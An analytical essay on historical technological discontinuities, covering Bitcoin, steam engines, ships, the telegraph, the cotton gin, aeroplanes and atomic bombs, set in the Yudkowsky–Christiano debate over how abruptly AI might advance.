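By the end of 2009, after nearly a year of operation, Bitcoin's ledger held payments between only 188 distinct pairs of payer and recipient. A rival with a tenth as much activity would have needed 19 pairs. If Yudkowsky's challenge is read literally and applied to that year, a few hobbyists could have supplied the precursor it requires. The challenge is hard only if one compares the precursor with Bitcoin in 2012 or later, when Bitcoin had already been growing for years.

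Other records also show that Bitcoin started small. *Modeling and Simulation of the Economics of Mining in the Bitcoin Market* (2016) puts total downloads of the software at 2,769 by 1 May 2010, sixteen months after its release, and at 30,589 four months later. Most early participants did nothing with their coins. In *Visualizing and Analyzing Entity Activity on the Bitcoin Network* (2019), 95% of participants in 2009 had received bitcoins only once, as had 85% in 2011.

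Blackburn, Huber and colleagues (2022) worked out who the early miners were in *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization*. One person can use many Bitcoin addresses, but the mining software left patterns in some apparently random strings, which helped the team link addresses with the same owner. Forum posts in which people had identified their own addresses confirmed more than 99% of the matches. Only 64 people or groups had mined most of the bitcoins created before the price reached a dollar in February 2011. Until mid-2010 they used the currency mainly to test it. Their forum posts were more often about compiling the program and connecting to the network, while later arrivals more often mentioned auctions, selling and PayPal.

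The network was also much less decentralised than its design required. For most of 2009 Nakamoto often controlled more than half of the computing power, and 28 other miners could at times have taken over the ledger and spent the same coins twice. Blackburn and colleagues found no sign that any of them did, and estimate that the network was about as secure as one with five equal miners. In its first two years Bitcoin was a working prototype that depended on the goodwill of a few enthusiasts.

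### Transactions, price and computing power

Nearly all Bitcoin transactions in 2009 were miners' rewards. Rewards cannot have made up most transactions in 2011, although Hou and Chen describe most transactions before 2012 as rewards. Each block carries one reward, and the network adds about 144 blocks a day, whereas Decentralised.co's *Bitcoin's growth in numbers* gives about 5,000 transactions a day for 2011. By 2019 there were more than 300,000 a day, an average growth of about two-thirds a year since 2011, and traffic had risen every year except 2018.

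The number of transactions per day then becomes a poor measure, because the block size limit allows only about seven transactions a second, or about 600,000 a day. *Blockchain Charts* recorded 418,036 on a day when one bitcoin cost about $120,000. Many of these transactions are also not purchases. Decentralised.co infers, from the way traffic follows the price, that a larger number of them come from traders moving coins between their own addresses.

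The price also started near zero. In October 2009 the site New Liberty Standard offered 1,309 bitcoins for a dollar, though there was almost nowhere to spend them. Laszlo Hanyecz made the first known purchase in May 2010, paying 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. In February 2011 one bitcoin was worth a dollar, and ten years later it was worth $46,257. So the price rose about 1,300-fold in its first sixteen months and then roughly tripled each year, on average, for a decade.

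Blackburn and colleagues put the total value of bitcoin at the end of that decade at $1.03 trillion, which is too high for the price they give. At that price, the roughly 18.6 million bitcoins that miners had created by then, out of a maximum of 21 million, were worth about $860 billion.

The network's computing power grew even faster. Narayanan and Clark estimate that at the time of the pizza purchase it was less than a trillionth of its 2017 level. That is at least forty doublings in about seven years, or one every two months. The growth came partly from better equipment, as miners moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips and then to custom hardware, and partly from people spending more on mining as bitcoin's price rose. Computing power measures what miners put in, and increasing it does not let the network process more payments.

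All of these series start close to zero and climb steeply for years, as the usefulness of aeroplanes did after the Wright Flyer. They have no earlier trend to compare with, because decentralised digital money did not exist before 2009. Testing whether Bitcoin broke a trend therefore requires an older and broader metric.

### e-gold and Liberty Reserve

That broader metric is the value or number of payments in digital money of any kind. By this measure, Bitcoin had large predecessors. E-gold, which Gerard calls quite popular, launched in 1996 and was backed by gold. People thought of it as anonymous, but the company kept records and gave them to the police. It closed in 2009 because it had never obtained the licence that American law requires of money transmitters. Liberty Reserve, in Costa Rica, ran from 2006 until 2013, and its founder, Arthur Budovsky, was sentenced to 20 years in prison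 for money laundering.

American prosecutors estimated that Liberty Reserve processed about 55 million transactions in those seven years, an average of nearly 8 million a year. Bitcoin handled about 2 million in 2011, its third year. By this measure, Bitcoin was a minor competitor for some years, and its launch made no visible difference to digital payments. A full test would need yearly totals for every such currency, which are hard to assemble because the companies kept their ledgers private.

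No single system therefore meets both halves of Yudkowsky's challenge. Liberty Reserve had far more than a tenth of Bitcoin's early transactions but few of its ideas. Most of those ideas were in b-money, which had no transactions.

### The argument from regulation

Yudkowsky offered an explanation for this in his September 2021 conversation with Christiano. He thinks modern economies reject small improvements, because regulators block them or the costs of complying cancel out the gain. Only an invention clever enough to get around the rules can grow. A version of e-gold that was 10% better would have been no use, he said: "e-gold is already illegal. you have to figure out Bitcoin." On this view, a payment system that the authorities can shut down is worth little, however good its technology, while one that they can't shut down may grow to a trillion dollars and draw in huge quantities of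 electricity and computer chips. He could imagine AI attracting investment in the same way, if somebody found a very profitable use that governments failed to stop.

The history supports part of this. E-gold and Liberty Reserve both ended when the authorities acted against the companies that ran them. Bitcoin reached a dollar just as Silk Road, an online black market that took payment in bitcoins, was opening, and no licensed company could have handled those payments. Gwern adds that Bitcoin also had no company to go bankrupt, so it could survive for years with a handful of users, whereas DigiCash had to succeed before its money ran out.

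But e-gold lasted thirteen years and Liberty Reserve seven, so being easy to shut down did not stop them from growing. According to Gerard, PayPal also began with the idea of evading regulation, then found that working within the system made a better business. Its success shows that a licensed improvement on e-gold was possible. It's unclear how much Bitcoin's resistance to shutdown mattered. A week after the software came out, a member of the mailing list predicted that no major government would let it operate on a large scale. Gerard observes that governments did let it, treating it much like any other new financial product and gradually applying existing rules. In 2009 and 2010, when a single determined miner could have wrecked it, it was too small for anyone to bother.

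Christiano did not accept the general argument either. He named factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors as things that people can legally improve, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. He also said that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI industry of 2021, but he did not say how he measured size, and the comparison depends on the measure. In the same conversation he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on computer hardware research. At the February 2021 price, Bitcoin's miners were earning about $15 billion a year in new coins, which is more than his figure for AI research but far less than the two figures combined.

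Bitcoin is harder for Christiano to dismiss because he also said that he is surprised when research produces something worth much more than it cost. He added that a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked because it worked. Nakamoto spent perhaps two years on the design and the first version of the software. Even if only a small fraction of the $860 billion is real value, the return was many thousands of times the cost. Christiano's best reply is probably that the market price is a bad guide to how useful Bitcoin is. Gerard argues that Bitcoin failed at everything Nakamoto hoped for, since its price is too unstable for savings and its fees are too high for small payments. Yudkowsky himself remarked that Bitcoin's market value had soared without much effect on housing or steel production.

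### What one success can show

Bitcoin shows that a precursor can have most of the technology and none of the effect. The parts of a circular system work only together, so b-money, which lacked one of them, did not work. People also want a currency largely because other people accept it, so the second-best currency may get far less use than the best, even if it is nearly as good. Yudkowsky also asked where the earlier company was that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. But online shops gain from size too, because buyers and sellers gather where the others already are. Small differences in quality are less likely to produce such large differences in use for a tool that is useful to one person working alone, whatever others choose.

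Bitcoin entered the debate because it succeeded, so it can't be used to estimate how often such jumps happen. A fair count would start from a list made without knowing the outcomes, such as every digital payment scheme proposed in the 1990s. Most of the known ones closed, like DigiCash, or never ran, like bit gold. The number of successes would also depend on how long each scheme was given to succeed, since Bitcoin would have counted as a failure in December 2009, when it had 220 people on its ledger.

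## Steam engines, ships, telegraphs and other industrial-era inventions

Gradualists count the Industrial Revolution among their best examples, but economic historians disagree about how gradual it was. The traditional account is that a burst of inventions between about 1760 and 1830 quickly transformed British industry. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes a 1992 challenge to this account by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, who argued that productivity had grown much more slowly than people thought and that the gains came from a few modernised industries. Even if they are right about the whole economy, a particular engine or ship could still have improved suddenly, so each invention has to be tested separately.

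### The steam engine

Thomas Newcomen developed a practical steam pump for draining mines in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Heating and cooling the cylinder on every stroke wasted a lot of coal. This hardly mattered at a coal mine, but the copper and tin mines of Cornwall had to bring their coal by sea from Wales.

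In 1769 James Watt patented an engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. He measured the saving in coal by an engine's *duty*, the number of pounds of water it raises one foot per bushel of coal. Duty is a good metric because payments depended on it. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged Cornish mines a third of the value of the coal the mines saved compared with a Newcomen engine.

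William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) collected many of the early figures, and the mine owner John Taylor compiled others. From 1811, the mine manager Joel Lean, and later his sons, published monthly reports on the engines working in Cornwall.

| Year | Engines | Average duty (millions) | Best duty (millions) | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1769 | 15 Newcomen engines at Newcastle | 5.6 | 7.4 | John Smeaton's survey, in Pole |
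| 1772 | Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine | – | 9.45 | Nuvolari |
| 1776 | Watt's engine | – | 21.6 | Taylor |
| 1793 | 17 Watt engines in Cornwall | 19.6 | – | Pole |
| 1798 | 21 Watt engines in Cornwall | 15.8 | 27 | Pole |
| 1813 | 29 engines in Cornwall | 19.5 | 26.4 | Lean's reports |
| 1828 | 57 engines in Cornwall | 37.1 | 76.8 | Lean's reports |
| 1835 | 51 engines in Cornwall | 47.8 | 91.7 | Lean's reports |

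The figures are rough. Nuvolari takes a bushel of coal as 84 pounds and Pole as 94, a difference of 12%. Watt calculated that some of his 1780s engines could reach 26 million, but Lean, quoted in Grace's Guide, found no record that any did.

How much Watt improved the steam engine depends on which older engine his is compared with. With the mines' agreement, Boulton and Watt used as their baseline two old Cornish engines that did about 7 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal, which made Watt's seem about three times as efficient. They left out the engines that Smeaton had improved through patient trials on a small model. Watt explained why in a letter to Smeaton, which Pole quotes: "our own interest makes us except your improved engines". Watt's engine of 1776 was only 2.3 times as efficient as Smeaton's best.

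There is also very little data on the earlier trend. If the trend runs through the best engine in Smeaton's survey of 1769 and the one he built in 1772, Watt's engine was about 6 years ahead of an exponential and 14 years ahead of a straight line. But Smeaton was probably improving engines much faster than anyone had since 1712. Pole found only scanty information about how much coal Cornish engines used before Smeaton. If the trend instead starts with Newcomen's first engine, and that engine was as good as the worst one in the survey, at 3.2 million, Watt's was 42 years ahead of an exponential and 113 years ahead of a straight line. The separate condenser probably broke the trend, but a range of 6 to 113 years is too wide to call the break robust.

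Even so, this case is awkward for Christiano, because people were already trying hard to save coal. Pole lists some of the attempts in Cornwall, where engineers shrank the fireplace and enlarged it again, led the flames around the boiler in a spiral, and tried boilers made of granite.

Progress then nearly stopped for a generation. Watt inspected the best engine of 1798 and declared that nobody could improve it. Nuvolari blames Watt's patent, which Parliament had extended to 1800 and which covered almost any engine that others might have wanted to build. Boulton and Watt refused to license it, and they obstructed rivals such as Jonathan Hornblower, who had built a two-cylinder engine in 1781. If we draw an exponential curve through the duty of Smeaton's engine of 1772 and the best Cornish engine of 1835, Watt's engine was 19 years ahead of the curve in 1776, but the best Watt engine was only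 about three years ahead in 1798. Watt's improvement would therefore hardly show in a plot of duty with one point every thirty years.

### Improvement by many hands

The Cornish engineers who came after Watt achieved more than he did, raising the best duty (work done per bushel of coal) by a factor of 3.4 between 1798 and 1835. In 1812 Richard Trevithick built the first engine of a new type, which used high-pressure steam and let it expand in the cylinder. He did not patent it, and others copied and improved it freely.

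Nuvolari calls this *collective invention*, a term from the economist Robert Allen for rival firms that openly share what they learn. Lean's reports listed each engine's design and duty, so every engineer could see what worked. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained from better engines across the whole district. Engineers worked from job to job, and a high duty in the reports helped them win the next one. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* found that Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, when its engines were the most efficient in the country. Pole wrote that the improvements since 1821 had been so gradual that it was hard to say who made each one, when or how.

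Christiano expects this kind of progress where many people work on a profitable problem, but it still came in bursts. The best duty rose from 45.4 million in 1825 to 59.7 million in 1827 and 76.8 million in 1828. Neither step alone was ten years ahead of the trend since 1813, but together they were about 9 years ahead of an exponential trend and 17 years ahead of a linear one. Progress slowed after about 1846, as this type of engine approached its limits.

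The better Cornish engines were slow to spread to the rest of the country. Manufacturers in northern England mostly kept Watt's low-pressure engines until at least the late 1840s. Some engineers there did not believe the Cornish figures. One of them, G. H. Palmer, calculated in 1838 from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed 44 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal, although the best Cornish engines had by then reached twice that. Public records going back 27 years had not convinced him, so people can overlook even an unbroken trend.

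### The *Great Eastern*

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) measures ships by an old formula that estimates cargo capacity in tons from a ship's length and width. The only long series of records it found was for the Royal Navy's largest battleships, from 1637 to 1876, so it used them to represent all ships. Isambard Kingdom Brunel and John Scott Russell's passenger ship, the *Great Eastern*, measured 22,990 tons at its launch in 1858, while the largest battleship until then measured 3,759. That put the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of the exponential trend, or 407 years ahead if ships are measured by weight.

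The jump shrinks to 11 years when measured against the hyperbola that AI Impacts fitted to the battleships, because growth in ship size was accelerating. The record tonnage grew by about 0.3% a year between 1701 and 1804, 0.8% between 1804 and 1852, and nearly 6% between 1852 and 1867. The hyperbola fits these records well, but it reaches infinity in about 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could have been more than 11 years ahead of it. The fastest growth also came after 1858, so a forecaster at the time could not have known about it.

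Later ships are a better guide to how far ahead the Great Eastern was when it launched in 1858. Nobody built a longer ship until 1899, one with a greater internal volume until 1901, or one that could carry more passengers until 1913. Shipbuilders took 41 to 55 years to catch up, far fewer than the exponential trend predicted but many more than the hyperbolic trend predicted.

AI Impacts doubts that the result comes from using battleships as a poor stand-in for merchant ships, because the largest ship in the world three years earlier, the passenger liner *Persia*, was only slightly bigger than the biggest battleships. The commercial record is a stronger reason for caution. The company expected the first voyage to America to bring in $700,000, but it brought in $120,000, and the company was paying $5,000 a day in interest. Brunel and Russell's backers paid for a size that hardly anyone needed.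 If size had been worth that much, rivals would probably have copied it sooner.

Ship size could also jump for good technical reasons. HMS *Warrior*, launched in 1860, was one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls, and its size was 77 years ahead of the exponential trend for battleships. Wooden ships were already near their size limit, and the hull of the long wooden frigate *Mersey* had strained until its seams opened. Iron removed that limit, and the Royal Navy soon built even larger ships.

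### The Atlantic telegraph

Until 1858, news crossed the Atlantic only as fast as a ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the average speed at which the best existing system could carry a 140-character message. By that measure, the first telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of trend, and a better one in 1866 was 1,335 years ahead. Both jumps are so large because ships had been getting faster only slowly.

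The second figure is so large partly because AI Impacts keeps the old expected pace after a single jump, even though a cable had already worked in 1858. Anyone who remembered that cable would have been much less surprised by the second. AI Impacts also notes that crossing one ocean is a narrow task, and that it expected narrow metrics to be more likely to jump. Chains of signalling towers had already carried messages quickly over land, but nobody could build them across the Atlantic.

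The first transatlantic cable was barely usable. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) recounts that Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10. The cable was still a leap in speed, because at those rates a message of 140 characters, or about 25 words, would have taken two to four hours, while a steamship took more than a week. The signals were weak, and operators had to repeat them. An engineer then raised the voltage, which destroyed the insulation, and the cable failed after six weeks and about 400 messages.

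Merchants could not reorganise their business around the 400 messages sent over the 1858 transatlantic cable. Lasting service began in July 1866, so the telegraph could not have had much effect on transatlantic trade or prices until 1866 at the earliest, eight years after the leap in speed. After that, a merchant in New York could learn the price of cotton in Liverpool on the same day, but the cotton still crossed by ship. Prices in two cities move together only when traders act on the news, which requires ships, credit and buyers. These slower steps limited how far the gap between prices could shrink.

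AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies the amount of information a line can carry each second by the distance it covers. By this measure, it found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts has since warned that the page contains errors, though it thinks the conclusion still holds. The series begins at about the time the telegraph came into use, so it could not show the arrival of the telegraph itself. It does suggest that the capacity of lines grew steadily once people had them, even while the time for a short message to cross the Atlantic fell from days to hours.

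### The cotton gin

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 used wire teeth to separate cotton fibre from its seeds, where earlier gins used rollers. It is popularly known for creating the American cotton industry almost overnight, with terrible consequences for the enslaved people whom planters forced to grow the crop. According to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin*, American cotton exports grew from less than 150,000 pounds before the gin to more than 18 million by the turn of the century.

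AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* measures the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. This figure had been growing by about 4% a year since the mid-eighteenth century. An improved version of Whitney's machine, about two years after the original, was 23 years ahead of that trend. Nobody has a reliable figure for the original. If it was nearly as good as the improved version, it was 25 years ahead, and if it made only half the gain, it was 13 years ahead. AI Impacts settled on a moderate discontinuity of 10 to 25 years.

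Most of the records are second- or third-hand claims about unnamed machines. Two older cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, seem to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts suspects that it is missing earlier records.

Pounds per day is also an imperfect measure of what planters wanted, because Whitney's gin was much better for some purposes and not for others. It damaged the fibre, and textile makers complained, but it could clean the short-fibred cotton that grew easily inland. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, yet some growers still used the older foot-powered gin in the 1860s.

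The cotton gin appears to have changed American cotton output less than is popularly believed. AI Impacts found that production was already growing quickly before 1793, when Eli Whitney invented his gin, and kept to a similar path afterwards. Exports in 1790 were unusually low, so a comparison that starts there exaggerates the gin's effect. Angela Lakwete, whose history of the gin was AI Impacts' main source, argues for continuity throughout the period. *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that very few historians have seriously studied the machine itself, so few others could confirm or dispute her view in detail.

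### Macroinventions and microinventions

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has terms for the difference between Watt and the Cornish engineers. *Innovation as economic history* (Nuvolari, 2026) explains them. A *microinvention* is a small step that improves or adapts an existing technique, and a *macroinvention* is a radical new idea without a clear precedent. Mokyr argues that people make microinventions in response to prices and markets, while macroinventions come largely from lucky discoveries that economic conditions do little to predict.

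Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2021), in *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, studied all 13,070 patents granted in England between 1700 and 1850. They scored each patent by how often technical and legal publications of the time referred to it, how many of ten modern reference books listed it, and how prominent its inventor was in biographical sources. They adjusted the scores for decade and industry, combined them into one index, and counted the top 0.5%, about 65 patents, as macroinventions. Watt's separate condenser ranked first.

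The yearly counts of macroinventions fitted a Poisson distribution, the pattern followed by events that happen independently of one another, like calls to a small telephone exchange. In this pattern, the counts vary only as much as chance implies. They bunch together more than that if one invention prompts others, or if good years encourage many inventors at once. The microinventions bunched strongly and also rose and fell with national income. More than half of the macroinventions came before 1800, but only 16% of the microinventions did.

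This supports Mokyr, and to some extent Yudkowsky, since it suggests that nobody could have predicted from economic conditions when the next big idea would come. But with only 65 events in 151 years, the test could easily miss a modest amount of bunching. The index also measures fame, and a famous invention may not have caused a jump in any metric. The top patents include John Barber's gas turbine, which nobody could make work well with the technology of the time. Other inventions, including the spinning mule, are missing because their inventors never patented them in England.

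Some of the results favour Christiano. Engineers had about three times the odds of other patentees of producing a macroinvention, and people from outside the relevant trade had no clear advantage. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects decisive inventions to come from unusual prototypes away from the main effort. The long delay before macroinventions raised productivity also fits Christiano's view. British productivity growth picked up only in the early 1820s, half a century after Watt's patent. Nuvolari and colleagues report that most historians now see this as the delayed effect of eighteenth-century macroinventions, which first needed many small improvements.

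### Why total output looks smooth

If Crafts and Harley are right that a few industries made the gains, that would explain why the national figures rose slowly. An industry that produces 1% of a country's output can suddenly triple its production and raise the total by only 2%.

Total output can grow smoothly even if every industry progresses only in sudden leaps, so an economist who saw only the total would describe steady progress. For example, an economy might have 1,000 equal industries, each with a one-in-fifty chance of doubling its output in any year and otherwise not changing. In a typical year about twenty of them double, and total output grows by 2%. In most years growth falls between 1.5% and 2.5%.

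World output combines even more industries, as well as countries that adopted the same inventions at different times. Its smoothness is good evidence for Christiano's view of the economy as a whole. Total output is close to the right metric for whether the world will change abruptly, and the inventions of the industrial era took decades to move it. Yudkowsky is also correct to reply that a sum of so many products is little evidence about any one of them. The *Great Eastern* and the Atlantic cable were hundreds of years ahead of trend, and neither would show up in a graph of world output.

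Total output hides leaps in individual industries only if the leaps are separate and each industry is small. An invention that improved most industries in the same year would show up in the total at once. Steam could have done this, since almost any factory could use it, but it spread slowly. Early engines burned too much coal to replace water, wind and animals in most places, and it took engineers more than a century of improvements to change that. The history of total output doesn't show whether an AI that can do many kinds of work would take as long to spread.

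## The aeroplane and the atomic bomb

Yudkowsky's case against gradualism relies on machines that work only past a threshold. A ship half the size of the *Great Eastern* still carries cargo, but an aeroplane with slightly too little lift stays on the ground, and a lump of uranium that is slightly too small does not explode. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the atomic bomb both had such a threshold, but the bomb could do far more than the aeroplane once past it.

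### From gliders to the Flyer

By 1903 several people had come close to building an aeroplane. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made hundreds of glides and explained why curved wings lift better than flat ones. He died after a crash in 1896. Hiram Maxim spent $100,000 on a flying machine and gave up. The French government paid for Clément Ader's machine, which also failed. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, flew powered models, but his full-size machine failed twice in late 1903. According to *Wright Brothers National Memorial, North Carolina* (East, 1961), a working model can mislead its builder because a machine twice as long needs about eight times the power.

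Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, began experimenting in 1899 and decided to master gliders before adding an engine. They shaped their 1901 glider using Lilienthal's tables of air pressure, but it lifted so poorly that Wilbur told his brother nobody would fly for a thousand years. Late that year they built a wind tunnel, a six-foot wooden box with a fan, and tested more than 200 model wings and other surfaces in about two months. They used the results to build a glider in 1902 that was about twice as efficient as any before it.

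The 1902 glider also solved the problem of control. The pilot could already twist the wings so that one side lifted more, but that side also met more air resistance, which could swing the glider round. The brothers added a movable rudder and connected it to the wires that twisted the wings, so that one movement of the pilot's hips worked both. They patented this glider rather than the powered machine, and courts in America and abroad upheld it as the basic aeroplane patent.

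They still needed power. No manufacturer could supply a light enough engine, so they built one with their mechanic, and they designed propellers that wasted much less power than Maxim's or Langley's. East gives these figures for the flights:

| Date | Machine | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1902 | Glider, longest glide | 622½ feet | 26 seconds |
| 17 December 1903 | Flyer, first flight | 120 feet | 12 seconds |
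| 17 December 1903 | Flyer, second flight | 175 feet | 12 seconds |
| 17 December 1903 | Flyer, third flight | 200 feet | 15 seconds |
| 17 December 1903 | Flyer, fourth flight | 852 feet | 59 seconds |
| 5 October 1905 | Flyer No. 3 | 24.2 miles | 38 minutes 3 seconds |

The glider had flown farther than the Flyer did in three of its four powered flights, and the Flyer's longest flight was only 37% longer than the glider's. The comparison favours the glider, because it flew downhill while the Flyer landed as high as it had started. Still, the Flyer was a modest step beyond the glider, which already had nearly all of the Flyer's parts. Even the Flyer's 40-foot wingspan followed gliders with wingspans of 17, 22 and 32 feet, although AI Impacts uses it as an example of a feature that starts high.

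The Flyer could also barely fly. It needed a strong wind to take off from level ground, and on 12 and 16 December the brothers had too little. On the 17th they had a 27 mph headwind. The National Park Service's *1903-The First Flight* gives the first flight's speed as 34 mph through the air but 6.8 mph over the ground. Less than two years later, the brothers' third machine flew 150 times as far as the Flyer ever had.

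Yudkowsky's point about the Flyer largely holds. In his transcript with Christiano, he said that the Wrights did build prototypes, "but they weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower". Such prototypes were impossible because lift grows with the square of speed. An aeroplane moving at a fifth of its normal speed gets about a twenty-fifth of the lift and stays on the ground. Anyone plotting the speed of powered aeroplanes would have had no data until December 1903, but someone plotting the length of controlled glides or the efficiency of wings would have expected the Wrights' success.

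### Why so few people were trying

The Wright brothers' letters support Christiano's view that few people were trying to build an aeroplane because the first ones would be of so little use. When their friend Octave Chanute offered them money, Wilbur declined, explaining that they had to treat time spent on flying as a dead loss to avoid neglecting their bicycle shop. An Associated Press representative in Dayton heard about their 59-second flight, which a garbled telegram gave as 57 seconds, and said that fifty-seven minutes might have been news. In 1904 the brothers made about a hundred flights lasting 45 minutes in total. The US Army turned down their first offers without investigating, and did not formally accept an aeroplane from them until August 1909.

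In the transcript by Christiano and colleagues, Bensinger tried to state the disagreement more precisely. On his reading, Yudkowsky thinks the Wrights knew an important secret, while Christiano thinks everyone knew roughly where to look and also knew that success would not make them rich.

Neither reading fits perfectly. The Wrights kept their wind-tunnel results secret, and no other experimenter would have data as extensive and reliable for at least another decade. But flight had already attracted money. The US War Department paid for Langley's attempt, the French government paid for Ader's, and Maxim paid for his own. The Wrights, two bicycle makers working in their spare time, beat all three. I count that against the view that the best-funded teams usually succeed first, though the Wrights' invention was worth very little for several years.

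### Speed records after 1903

The Flyer was the first powered aeroplane to fly under control, so there was no earlier trend in aeroplane speeds to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers 1903 to 1976 and finds only one record more than ten years ahead of trend, set by the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956. Speed records had been rising by 16 mph a year on average, and the British jet was 19 years, or roughly 300 mph, ahead of that trend. Records then rose by 129 mph a year until 1965.

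Surprisingly, this jump came from Britain. According to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, the country was far behind in supersonic design in the late 1940s, and the government ordered a research aircraft to catch up. The jump also depends on which flights are counted. AI Impacts used only official records by aircraft that could take off under their own power, which leaves out the bomber-launched American rocket planes that had been flying faster than sound since 1947.

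AI Impacts also tracked an older metric, the top speed for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic, which gives a better idea of when the aeroplane began to matter. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, averaged 106 knots, against 18.6 knots for the steamship *Oregon* in 1884, and was 351 years ahead of trend. The aeroplane did eventually produce a very large leap, but only after sixteen years of publicly reported improvement.

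### The chain reaction

When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Some escape the material, some hit nuclei without splitting them, and the rest split further nuclei. The *multiplication factor*, *k*, is the average number of further splits that each split causes.

Engineers can raise *k* smoothly by making the pile of uranium larger, because a neutron then passes more nuclei before it reaches the surface and fewer neutrons escape. The output, however, rises more and more steeply as *k* approaches 1. While *k* is below 1, each chain dies out, and a pile with a steady trickle of stray neutrons settles at an output proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − *k*). That is 10 times the trickle when *k* is 0.9, 100 times when it is 0.99 and 1,000 times when it is 0.999. At 1 the formula breaks down, and above 1 the reaction grows until something stops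 it.

The first pile to pass this point was in a squash court at the University of Chicago, in December 1942. Yudkowsky remarked that there had been an almost-critical pile beforehand, but only an hour earlier. The builders were still not surprised, because 1 − *k* falls steadily to zero as a pile grows. Enrico Fermi's team could plot the reciprocal of the neutron count after each new layer and see where the line would reach zero. Both sides of the dispute can draw some support from this, since a smooth metric predicted the jump, but only people who already understood the physics would have known to plot it.

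A bomb needs *k* to be well above 1, because the explosion blows the material apart in about a millionth of a second. If each split causes two more, the eightieth generation alone splits nearly half the atoms in a kilogram of uranium, about ten billion times as many as if each split caused 1.5 more on average.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that this threshold had little to do with the leap in the power of explosives. Older explosives also work by chain reactions, but they get their energy from chemical reactions, while the bombs of 1945 got theirs from nuclear ones. Scientists discovered fission only in 1938, and even if bombs had improved gradually from then until 1945, each of those years would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Yudkowsky compares AI to a single nuclear pile going critical, so Grace warns against treating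 the sudden jump in explosive power as extra evidence for his comparison.

### Energy per kilogram

In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, with an exponential trend going back to gunpowder and finds that it was about 7,000 years ahead. A straight line, or an exponential that leaves out gunpowder, still puts it more than 3,000 years ahead. No reasonable choice of curve eliminates the jump. The comparison slightly understates the jump because it uses the weight of the whole nuclear bomb but only the weight of the explosive in a conventional one.

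The atomic bomb was a jump of roughly 2,500-fold. That equals many years of progress at the earlier rate, partly because explosives had been improving by only about 0.1% a year on an exponential trend.

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, explains why no explosive fell between chemical explosives and the atomic bomb in energy per kilogram. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and compressed hydrogen, the most energy-dense chemical fuel in her table, holds 142. The weakest nuclear source in the table holds more than 580,000, and uranium about 80 million. Per kilogram, Fat Man released less than a thousandth of the energy uranium could in principle provide, but still thousands of times more than any chemical explosive.

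A better source of energy does not always produce a leap. The first jet cars to beat piston-engined cars were only slightly faster, and later ones kept improving. Grace thinks bombs were different because a nuclear explosion needs a minimum amount of material, which ruled out weak early versions. A commenter on her post objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, a later American weapon with the force of about ten tons of TNT. Another reader replied that even the Davy Crockett is similar to other nuclear weapons in energy per kilogram. Uranium and plutonium were also so scarce in 1945 that nobody had much reason to build a deliberately weak bomb.

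### Dollars, deaths and aircraft

Armies pay for destruction, and energy per kilogram is only one part of that. AI Impacts made rough estimates of what the same explosive energy cost from different sources, mostly in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
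| Average atomic bomb built by 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| Planned US weapons, 2013 | $400 |

By this measure the first atomic bombs were no improvement. The comparison slightly understates their performance, because the prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the material, not casings and fuses. AI Impacts found too few earlier prices to draw a trend, so it could not say how many years ahead of or behind the trend the bombs were.

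In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano used a different measure, the cost per death. He took a figure of £5,000 per death for conventional firebombing, guessed that this was about $10,000, and assumed that each atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people. On those figures, killing as many people by firebombing as two atomic bombs did would have cost $2 billion. This is about the same as the whole Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, which cost roughly $1.9 billion at the time, or about $26 billion in 2014 dollars. If the £5,000 is in wartime pounds, worth about $4 each, the atomic bombs cost half as much per death as firebombing. Christiano estimates that they were ten times cheaper than firebombing by 1950, when America had more than a hundred of them.

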